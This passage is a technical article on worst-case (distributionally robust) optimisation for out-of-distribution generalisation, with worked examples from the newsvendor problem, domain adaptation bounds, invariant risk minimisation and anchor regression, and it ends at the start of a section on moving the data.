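# Worst-case robust optimisation for out-of-distribution generalisation, and why it tends to be too pessimistic

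## What worst-case training is and why people wanted it

Worst-case robust optimisation, usually called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), is a way of training a predictive model for conditions that may differ from those in its training data. The designer specifies a set of probability distributions that future data might follow, then looks for the model with the lowest loss under whichever distribution is worst for that model. The idea dates from inventory planning in the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers took it up in the 2000s for settings where training data and real conditions differ. For much of that time, critics have said it is too pessimistic.

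### Risk, ordinary training and distribution shift

A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes an input $x$ and predicts a label $y$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ scores each mistake, for instance as the squared distance between prediction and label. The *risk* of the model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss on examples from $P$:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

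Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so people choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on a sample from it. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. With enough examples, the average loss comes close to the risk, and the model should do about as well on new examples as it did in training, provided they also come from $P$. In a distribution shift, the new examples come from a different distribution, which can happen in several ways.

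In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including one of 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps (unattended cameras that photograph passing animals). An ecologist might train a model on photographs from some cameras and then use it to label the species in photographs from others. The scenery differs at the new cameras, but an animal's species doesn't depend on which camera photographed it.

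The frequency of the labels may change instead. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it. A model fitted to the old rate tends to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases, so the true rate may well be above 5%.

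Sometimes the mix of groups changes. Koh and colleagues report that a land-use classifier for satellite images reaches 55.3% accuracy on the Americas but only 32.8% on Africa, although its training data cover both regions. Average accuracy over the training mix hides this gap. If an agency used the classifier mostly on African images, its accuracy would fall towards 32.8%, even without any new kinds of images.

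Finally, in conditional shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose a lender records income but not rent. Borrowers with the same income are more likely to repay in a town with low rents than in one with high rents, but the lender's data can't explain the difference. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of conditional shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders like this, and contrasts tabular data with computer vision, where good human labels stay consistent across images.

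These kinds of shift overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise sharply, even though people with pneumonia cough as they did before. Only the base rate of pneumonia has changed, but this also changes the conditional relation that a model uses to predict disease from symptoms.

### The min-max objective

Worst-case training replaces the single distribution $P$ with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of distributions that the designer wants to be ready for, and solves

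$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; R_Q(\theta).$$

One can read this as a game in which the learner first commits to a model and an adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which that model does worst. The learner incurs the resulting risk. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the adversary's half of the game "nature's subproblem" in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Because the adversary moves second, it can choose a different distribution for each model, so a model that does badly on even one distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ has a high worst-case risk.

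If the real test distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the model's risk on it is guaranteed to be at most the value of the game, which is the worst-case risk the learner has already computed. The learner does not need to know which distribution in the set will turn up, or how likely each one is.

The result depends on which distributions the set $\mathcal{U}$ contains. If it contains only the training distribution, worst-case training is the same as ordinary training. Adding distributions can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it, because the maximum is taken over a larger set. Common choices include all reweightings of the training data within some limit (an f-divergence ball) and all distributions reachable by moving data points a short distance (a Wasserstein ball).

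One reason to plan for the worst distribution in the set, rather than an average over the set, is that averaging requires probabilities for the distributions themselves, which are often unavailable. There is also a psychological precedent, which Kuhn and colleagues connect with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Offered a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn with an unknown mix, many people prefer the known urn even when the unknown one might give equal or better odds. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a formal decision rule that accommodates this aversion by choosing the option whose lowest expected utility, over a set of probability distributions, is highest. DRO applies the same rule to losses.

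### From newspapers to classifiers

Herbert Scarf worked out the pioneering case in 1958. A newsvendor buys papers at cost $c$, sells them at price $p$ and gets nothing for leftovers. If he knew the distribution of demand, he would order just enough to cover demand with probability $\eta = 1 - c/p$. Scarf supposed that he knows only the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and asked which order earns most against the least favourable distribution with that mean and spread. The answer, as Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate it, is

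$$q^* = m + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

as long as $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(m^2+\sigma^2)$. Below that threshold the newsvendor should order nothing at all.

With mean 50, variance 50 and $\eta = 0.9$, the formula gives an order of 59.4 papers. The adversary responds with a distribution in which demand is about 48 with probability 0.9 and about 71 with probability 0.1. Real demand doesn't look like that, but assuming a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives almost the same order, 59.1. Scarf noticed this agreement and found that it held for $\eta$ between 0.05 and 0.95. Above that range the two orders diverge, and at $\eta = 0.99$ the robust order is about 85 papers, compared with 66 for the bell curve.

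The rule does worse when demand varies more. With mean 50 and variance 2,500, as in an exponential distribution, the threshold is 0.5, so a robust newsvendor orders nothing if his papers cost more than half their selling price. If demand really were exponential and $\eta$ were 0.45, his best order would be about 30.

Wang, Glynn and Ye, as cited by Das and colleagues, argued that a two-point worst case is unrealistic and that a decision which guards against it may do badly in more likely scenarios. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. They show that Scarf's order is also the best one for a particular heavy-tailed demand distribution with infinite variance. In their experiments at high values of $\eta$, the robust order beat the conventional one when they mixed even a little heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution. The calculations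 partly support both sides, since guarding against the unrealistic worst case gives a sensible order at a variance of 50 but leaves the stall empty at 2,500.

In operations research, Soyster (1973) dropped probabilities altogether and looked for the decision that does best under the worst values of the uncertain quantities within some set. This is robust optimisation in the strict sense, and it was neglected until the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, then studied 90 planning problems from a standard test collection. When they perturbed the data slightly, plans that had been optimal could violate their constraints severely. The robust plans still met the constraints and, to the researchers' surprise, were almost as good as the optimal ones.

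Robust optimisation treats every value in the uncertainty set alike and optimises for the worst one. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this made it too conservative for many practical uses and prompted researchers to study distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In DRO, the adversary chooses a whole distribution instead of a single value, and the learner's loss is averaged over that distribution. DRO was therefore developed partly to reduce pessimism, although it now has a reputation for being pessimistic itself.

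Bagnell (2005) brought the approach to supervised learning in *Robust Supervised Learning*. He observed that in robotics and medical diagnosis, test data routinely don't follow the training distribution. He let the test distribution differ from the training distribution by a bounded amount, and derived an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods and makes them more robust to changes in the inputs.

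Worst-case training was attractive for two reasons. First, a model can score well on average and still fail on rare groups, as the satellite classifier shows, because ordinary training minimises average loss and a small group contributes little to it. Second, better models alone have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites several studies in which state-of-the-art systems for vision, language modelling and question answering lost much of their performance under shift.

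We also cannot sample the test distribution in advance. Koh and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to collect training data from every hospital or camera site of interest. If we have data from the new setting, we can correct for the shift more directly. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in the old and new settings. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new frequency of each label from unlabelled test data and reweight accordingly. Both methods need some access to the test distribution. Worst-case training needs only a description of what that distribution might be, and the adversary picks the worst case that fits the description.

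### One feature, worked through

A small example shows what the bargain costs. Let $Y$ be a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, say the deviation of a room's temperature from normal in suitable units. A sensor reports

$$X = Y + \text{noise} + d,$$

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 0.25 and is independent of $Y$, and $d$ is a calibration error. In the training data $d = 0$. In use it may be anything between $-D$ and $D$. This is a conditional shift, because the same reading goes with a different temperature once the sensor has drifted.

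The predictor is $aX$, with one number $a$ to choose. Its error is $(1-a)Y - a\cdot\text{noise} - ad$, so its expected squared error is

$$R_d(a) = (1-a)^2 + a^2(0.25 + d^2).$$

The risk grows with $d^2$, whatever the value of $a$, so the adversary always plays $d = D$ or $d = -D$. (Adding a constant to the predictor would not help, since the adversary would simply pick the sign that makes things worse.) Setting the derivative of $R_D(a)$ to zero gives the robust choice

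$$a = \frac{1}{1.25 + D^2}.$$

Ordinary training is the case $D = 0$ and gives $a = 0.8$. The table shows the risk of three predictors, each designed for a different $D$, when the actual shift is 0, 1 or 3. For comparison, ignoring the sensor and always predicting 0 has a risk of 1.00.

| Planned for | $a$ | Risk at $d=0$ | Risk at $d=1$ | Risk at $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D=0$ (ordinary training) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 5.96 |
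| $D=1$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| $D=3$ | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column shows the case for worst-case training. At $d = 3$, the ordinary predictor does about six times as badly as ignoring the sensor, while the predictor planned for $D = 3$ does slightly better than that baseline because it nearly ignores the sensor too. Without drift, it removes 18% of the variance in $Y$, compared with 80% for ordinary training.

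Planning for $D = 3$ may not be worthwhile even if a shift does occur. At $d = 1$, the resulting predictor has a risk of 0.83, against 0.84 for ordinary training, and it does better than the predictor planned for $D = 1$ only when the drift exceeds about 1.56. Suppose that the sensor works correctly 95% of the time and drifts by 3 the rest of the time. The average risks are then 0.49 for ordinary training, 0.45 for the plan with $D = 1$ and 0.82 for the plan with $D = 3$. The plan with $D = 3$ does worst, even though the shift it fully protects against does occur, because the min-max objective doesn't account for how often a shift happens.

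### Three faults under one name

People mean different things when they call such methods pessimistic. *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information* (Zhu, Zhang and Ye, 2006) describes Scarf's solution as "quite pessimistic" because it minimises the worst-case cost, and instead compares each decision with the best one available under the same distribution. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Qiao and Peng, 2023) criticises "overly pessimistic modeling with low generalization confidence". The sensor example helps to distinguish the possible meanings.

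A *loose guarantee* is an upper limit on loss that is far above the actual loss. The ordinary predictor's worst risk over all drifts up to 3 is 5.96, about thirty times its risk of 0.20 when the sensor is sound. The predictor still forecasts well when the sensor is sound, but the worst-case figure can mislead people who rely on it, such as a buyer who turns down a perfectly good sensor. The predictor planned for $D = 3$ has a fairly tight guarantee, with a guaranteed risk of 0.90 and an actual risk of 0.82, but its forecasts are poor.

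This poor performance is *costly caution*, meaning accuracy or confidence lost by preparing for shifts that do not happen. The loss of accuracy is the gap between 0.82 and 0.20 in the column for $d = 0$. The loss of confidence appears in the forecasts. Given a reading of 2, the ordinary predictor forecasts 1.6, while the one planned for $D = 3$ forecasts 0.2, which is barely different from normal.

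The remaining fault is *no gain*, where robust training gives the same result as ordinary training. The outcome at $d = 1$, 0.83 against 0.84, comes close to this, although the two predictors are very different. An exact case arises if the sensor stays sound but the temperature gains extra independent variation, with variance up to $V$, that the sensor cannot pick up. Every predictor's worst-case risk then rises by $V$, which weakens the guarantee but leaves the ranking of predictors unchanged, so the robust choice is still $a = 0.8$.

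This problem also arises in less artificial cases. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, which treats covariate shift as a game between a learner and an adversary, links the benefit of reweighting to how badly the model class fits the truth. If the true curve is nearly straight, a learner that fits straight lines will get almost the same best line wherever the inputs fall, so reweighting them achieves little. A 2018 proof showed that, for one popular form of DRO, the problem can arise in classification even without such a good fit.

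## Why no method can generalise to every test distribution

Suppose the uncertainty set contains every possible distribution of inputs and labels. A classifier assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to the $K$ possible labels of an input, and its log loss is $-\ln p_y$ if the true label is $y$. An adversary who may attach any label to any input picks the label with the lowest probability. The $K$ probabilities sum to 1, so the lowest is at most $1/K$, and

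$$\max_y\,(-\ln p_y) \;=\; -\ln \min_y p_y \;\ge\; \ln K.$$

Equality holds only when every label gets probability $1/K$. The prediction that minimises the worst-case loss is therefore uniform for every input, with a loss of 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.

This argument does not depend on the training data. A million correctly labelled photographs would not change the result, because the uncertainty set would still contain a distribution in which each of them has a different label. Suppose a ten-class model puts 99% on the right label and spreads the rest evenly. Its loss is 0.01 on data like the training data but 6.80 in the worst case, so the min-max objective prefers a model that has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability. That uniform model's loss is exactly 2.30 on every distribution, so its worst-case guarantee is tight. The objective is too cautious because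 it gives up all of the model's confidence to reduce the worst-case loss.

The data start to matter again once the adversary has limits. Suppose the training labels follow a fixed rule and the adversary may relabel at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of future inputs. A model that gives probability $p$ to the rule's label and splits the rest evenly has a worst-case loss of

$$-(1-\epsilon)\ln p \;-\; \epsilon \ln\frac{1-p}{K-1},$$

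which is lowest at $p = 1-\epsilon$. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model should be 90% confident, and its worst-case loss is 0.54. At $\epsilon = 0.9$ the answer is uniform again.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert reached a related conclusion in the 1990s by averaging over possible worlds instead of taking the worst one. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, he showed that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible worlds where the first has the lower error on inputs outside the training sample as worlds where the second does.

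Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the argument with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and predicts whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four ways to label those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Its average error across the four cases is 1/2, whatever algorithm it used and whatever the first six bowls tasted like. Cross-validation, which chooses the model that does best on held-out data, therefore has the same average error as choosing the model that does worst.

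This average gives every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each unseen label is drawn independently and uniformly at random. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, objected that learning is impossible by definition in such a universe. The no-free-lunch average is also a kind of worst case, since random labels are the adversary's best strategy in the game above, because no classifier can then get its expected log loss below $\ln K$.

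The theorem does not show that all algorithms do equally well in practice, and Wolpert explicitly denied claiming this. But he did argue that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify the assumption that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify weighting all labellings equally. The result also depends on the loss function. Wolpert noted that some algorithms are better than others a priori under quadratic loss. The same is true under log loss, because the uniform prediction has a lower average loss than any other when labels are random.

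Sterkenburg and Grünwald retain a weaker claim that does not rely on an average: for any learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. Every such learner has a built-in bias towards some situations. They argue that many standard algorithms also take a model class that the user chooses, and that these algorithms can be justified relative to that choice. The uncertainty set in worst-case training is another such input, and the guarantee holds only relative to that set.

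### What the error in a new domain depends on

A more useful question is how far performance can fall between two particular distributions, a *source* that supplies the labelled training data and a *target* where the model will be used. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the target error of any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$. Leaving aside sampling error, the bound is

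$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda.$$

The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's error on the source, which we can estimate from labelled data.

The middle term measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and the distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of classifiers. One can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the further apart the domains are.

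The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has low error on both domains.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound. For example, if a spam filter misclassifies 5% of its old users' mail, half the distance to a new user's mail is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, then it misclassifies at most 19% of the new user's mail.

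In practice the guarantee can be very loose. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain and a class of VC dimension $v$ (a measure of its flexibility), the bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ has an extra term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $v = 10$, $m = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.57, more than the error of a coin toss. A million examples reduce it to 0.07. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already removed one source of pessimism. Their simplest bound used a measure that counted any difference between the two distributions. They call this measure "overly strict" because many such differences cannot affect any classifier in the class.

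Without target labels, $\lambda$ is unknown. Many algorithms keep the first two terms small by learning a representation in which source and target inputs have similar distributions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such an algorithm fully achieves its objective but the target error is still arbitrarily bad.

### Two worlds with the same data

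Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* whether a better algorithm could do without some of these conditions. They gave the learner labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which is more than worst-case training usually has. They also assumed covariate shift, meaning that the labelling rule is the same for source and target data.

One construction uses evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points. The model class consists of thresholds, which assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. As the points get closer together, every interval holds nearly the same share of source and target points, so the distance between the domains shrinks towards zero.

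In one possible world the even-numbered points all have label 0, and in another they all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because no point occurs in both domains and so no label can conflict. The learner sees the same data in either world, and more data of the same kind would not help it tell them apart. Any classifier it produces has errors in the two worlds that add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A second theorem gives the same result when $\lambda$ is small but the distance is not. A guarantee that covers every case therefore requires both to be small, and assuming covariate shift as well then adds nothing.

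Reweighting the source data to resemble the target does not solve the problem. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else, while target inputs all lie above 0.9. The best threshold classifier on the source predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it mislabels only the inputs above 0.9. If target labels follow the source rule, this classifier is wrong on the whole target, and reweighting corrects it completely. If the target labels are all 0 instead, ordinary training makes no errors on the target, and reweighting mislabels all of it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make this second case compatible with covariate shift by interleaving source and target points as before. The learner then cannot tell whether reweighting will help or hurt.

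### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) names covariate shift as an assumption that can make useful guarantees possible. As the interleaved points show, the inputs must also overlap. If the source density is at least $\beta$ times the target density at every input, and the labelling rule is fixed, then for any non-negative loss

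$$R_T(\theta) \;\le\; R_S(\theta)/\beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a source error of 2% guarantees a target error of at most 4%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving every target point a tiny probability under the source would not change their examples, since a learner would hardly ever see those points. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, most of it can be unlabelled target data, which is often cheap to collect.

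Another assumption is that the test distribution is a mixture of groups in the training data. If group $g$ has share $w_g$ in the test data, then

$$R_Q(\theta) \;=\; \sum_g w_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g R_g(\theta),$$

so the highest group risk is a guarantee for every mixture. On any mix of images from the Americas and Africa, for example, the satellite classifier is at least as accurate as on Africa alone. The guarantee does not extend to a continent outside the mix, or to new buildings in Africa that look different from the old ones.

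### Mechanisms that stay the same

To go beyond mixtures, one can assume that something about how the labels arise stays constant. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment, or group, and 20 in another, while the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. If something later sets $X_2$ to a million, the predictions from the regression on both variables become very inaccurate, while those from the regression on $X_1$ alone don't change.

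Minimising the highest risk across the two environments would not find the stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks, and here every such average is minimised by a predictor that uses $X_2$. Their coloured-digit task has the same problem. A digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while its colour does so with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Colour is more accurate than shape even in the worse training environment, so choosing between them by worst-case training accuracy would select colour.

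Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for representations of the inputs on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Among these, it picks the one with the lowest total risk. The practical version replaces the optimality requirement with a penalty that grows the more steeply each environment's risk changes when one rescales the model's output.

IRM assumes that the data come with environment labels and that the average of $Y$, given its direct causes, is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that prediction would be impossible if the way $Y$ arises could change arbitrarily, as in the derivation with free labels. The training environments must also differ enough from each other. For a linear model with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, their theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ suitably varied environments, or more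 than 12 when $d = 20$ and $r = 10$. They call this requirement pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough. In synthetic tests with three environments, IRM usually estimated the causal weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ordinary training did.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail when there are too few training environments. The paper assumes that each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. All features are normally distributed around means that depend on the label. With infinite data from $E$ environments and a linear model, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, IRM relies on environmental features,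 and some predictor that uses only those features has lower training risk than the best invariant one.

The threshold comes from counting equations. A weighted sum of environmental features looks invariant if its best coefficient is the same in every environment. This imposes one equation per environment, and there are $d_e$ weights to satisfy them with. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1, and their means for examples labelled $+1$ are $(3, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 3)$ in the other, with the signs reversed for examples labelled $-1$. The sum of the two features then has a mean of 4 in both environments and predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 84% for an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. If a later environment reverses the signs of the environmental means, the sum's accuracy falls to 0.2%. In a third training environment with means $(3, -1)$,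 the sum would have a mean of 2 and a different best coefficient, so it would no longer look invariant.

This helps explain the encouraging results with two environments, at least for the simple examples, where a single feature such as $X_2$ or colour carries the unstable relation. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than training environments. For non-linear models, they show that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the invariant predictor on almost all training data. But once the test environment is different enough, this predictor can still behave like an ordinarily trained one, so it brings no gain in the situations IRM was designed for.

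In more recent theorems, generalisation also depends on restrictions. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) studies models that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If the domains are unrestricted, the relevant VC dimension is infinite, so good performance on the observed domains gives no uniform guarantee for new ones. Learning becomes possible with enough training domains if the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance differs between domains only in scale. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since models in synthetic experiments also generalised when each domain had its own random covariance. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a model must be optimal on all the training domains to generalise, but that this is not enough without a further condition. A method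 that gives up accuracy on the training domains to gain invariance may therefore fail to meet this requirement.

### What unlimited protection costs

Even when an invariant predictor exists, using it can be too cautious. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) consider linear causal models and an adversary that can intervene with any strength on any of the inputs, but not on $Y$. The predictor with the causal coefficients then has the lowest worst-case squared error. On the training distribution, it can never beat ordinary least squares and may do much worse. They argue that exact invariance is often too conservative because real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large.

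Their alternative uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable such as location or experimental batch that comes from outside the system and shifts some of its variables. Anchor regression splits the prediction error into a part that is linearly predictable from $A$ and a remainder, and multiplies the first part by a chosen number $\gamma$:

$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^{\top}b))^2\big].$$

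Here $P_A$ is the projection onto $A$ and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. Larger values give the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to a certain strength. Under suitable conditions, the coefficients approach the causal ones as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

The chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$ illustrates the drawback. Let the noise in $Y$ have variance 10, and let an anchor $A$ with mean 0 and variance 1 shift $X_2$, so that $X_2 = Y + \text{noise} + A$. The best weights are $a$ on $X_2$ and $1-a$ on $X_1$, where $a = 10/(11+\gamma)$. If $A$ later takes a fixed value $s$, the expected squared error is $10(1-a)^2 + a^2(1+s^2)$, which is similar to the error for the drifting sensor.

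| $\gamma$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error in training | Error at $s=2$ | Error at $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.83 | 1.67 | 3.75 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8.30 | 8.32 | 9.10 |
| ∞ (causal) | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The causal predictor has the same error however far $X_2$ moves, but in training that error is six times that of least squares. It does better than least squares only when the shift exceeds about 3.6 standard deviations of the anchor in the training data. With $\gamma = 4$, the training error is only a fifth higher than that of least squares, and the error at a shift of 2 is the lowest in the table.

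The choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of $\gamma$. If the anchor had not affected any of the variables in training, no part of the error would have been predictable from it, and every positive $\gamma$ would have given the least-squares predictor. A later shift in $X_2$ would then increase the error as much as it does under ordinary least squares.

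## Worst cases over balls around the training data, 2005 to 2018

Anchor regression needs a variable that already shifted the system during training. A designer without one can instead state how far the test distribution may lie from the training distribution, and use the ball of all distributions within that distance as the uncertainty set. Bagnell's 2005 algorithm did this for supervised learning. In operations research, such balls replaced sets like Scarf's, which fix only the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues explain that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these older sets always include some that plentiful data would rule out. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and others in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, therefore built their sets around a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. Unlike the older sets, these have a radius that the designer can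 shrink as data accumulate.

### Reweighting the training data

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ another distribution that produces no points that are impossible under $P$. The density ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ is the number of times more often $z$ occurs under $Q$ than under $P$. An f-divergence measures how far these ratios are from 1:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w(z))],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. If the ball has radius $\delta$, the adversary's task is to choose weights:

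$$\max_{w \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_P[w(z)\,\ell(z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[w(z)] = 1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[f(w(z))] \le \delta.$$

Every training example starts with weight 1. The adversary raises the weights of examples with high losses and lowers the others, but cannot add new examples.

The choice of $f$ determines how steeply the weights rise with the loss. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, $f(w) = w \ln w$ and the worst-case weights are exponential:

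$$w(z) = \frac{e^{\ell(z)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell(z)/\tau}]}.$$

The number $\tau$ falls as the radius grows, which makes the weights more unequal.

Another choice sets $f$ to zero for weights up to $1/\alpha$ and to infinity above that. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and none to the rest. The worst case is the average loss over that fraction, called the conditional value at risk in finance. Kuhn and colleagues recount a general result that, under a technical condition, every "coherent" risk measure, including this one, equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

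The chi-square divergence uses $f(w) = (w-1)^2$ and has the simplest answer. Write $\mu$ for the mean loss and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. Because the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] = \mu + \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)] \le \mu + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma,$$

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches this limit with the weights $w = 1 + \sqrt{\delta}\,(\ell-\mu)/\sigma$, as long as none of them is negative. For a larger radius, the formula overstates the worst case.

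Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this result to reduce overfitting. They want a model whose loss is low on average and varies little between examples, since the average is then a more reliable estimate of the risk. Penalising the variance directly usually gives a non-convex problem, which is hard to solve. The worst-case loss over a chi-square ball is nearly equal to the variance-penalised loss, and it is convex whenever the original loss is.

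### Two losses, worked through

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of the training points and 2.0 on the other 10%. The mean loss is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.57. For a chi-square ball with $\delta = 0.5$, the worst-case loss is

$$0.29 + \sqrt{0.5}\times 0.57 = 0.69.$$

The adversary gives each easy point a weight of 0.76 and each hard point a weight of 3.12, which raises the hard points' share of the distribution from 10% to 31%. At $\delta = 9$ the weight of each hard point reaches 10 and the weight of each easy point falls to zero. The worst-case loss is then 2.0 and stays there at any larger radius.

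With only two loss values, the other divergences give the same worst case if one adjusts the radius. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.17 gives it, and so does the conditional value at risk for the worst 32% of points. The three methods would differ on a rare additional point with a loss of 4. The chi-square rule would give that point 1.8 times the weight of a hard point, and the exponential rule for Kullback-Leibler would give it 4.4 times the weight. Conditional value at risk would weight them equally, because the hard points already have the maximum weight it allows.

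The calculation does not depend on why the hard points are hard. If they are satellite images from a region that the model handles badly, tripling their weight corrects for the small weight that a minority gets in ordinary training. But if they are images with wrong labels, it triples the penalty for not reproducing the errors, a problem that later outlier-robust variants are meant to fix. The first effect was stronger in Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, where robust training did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

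### Moving the data

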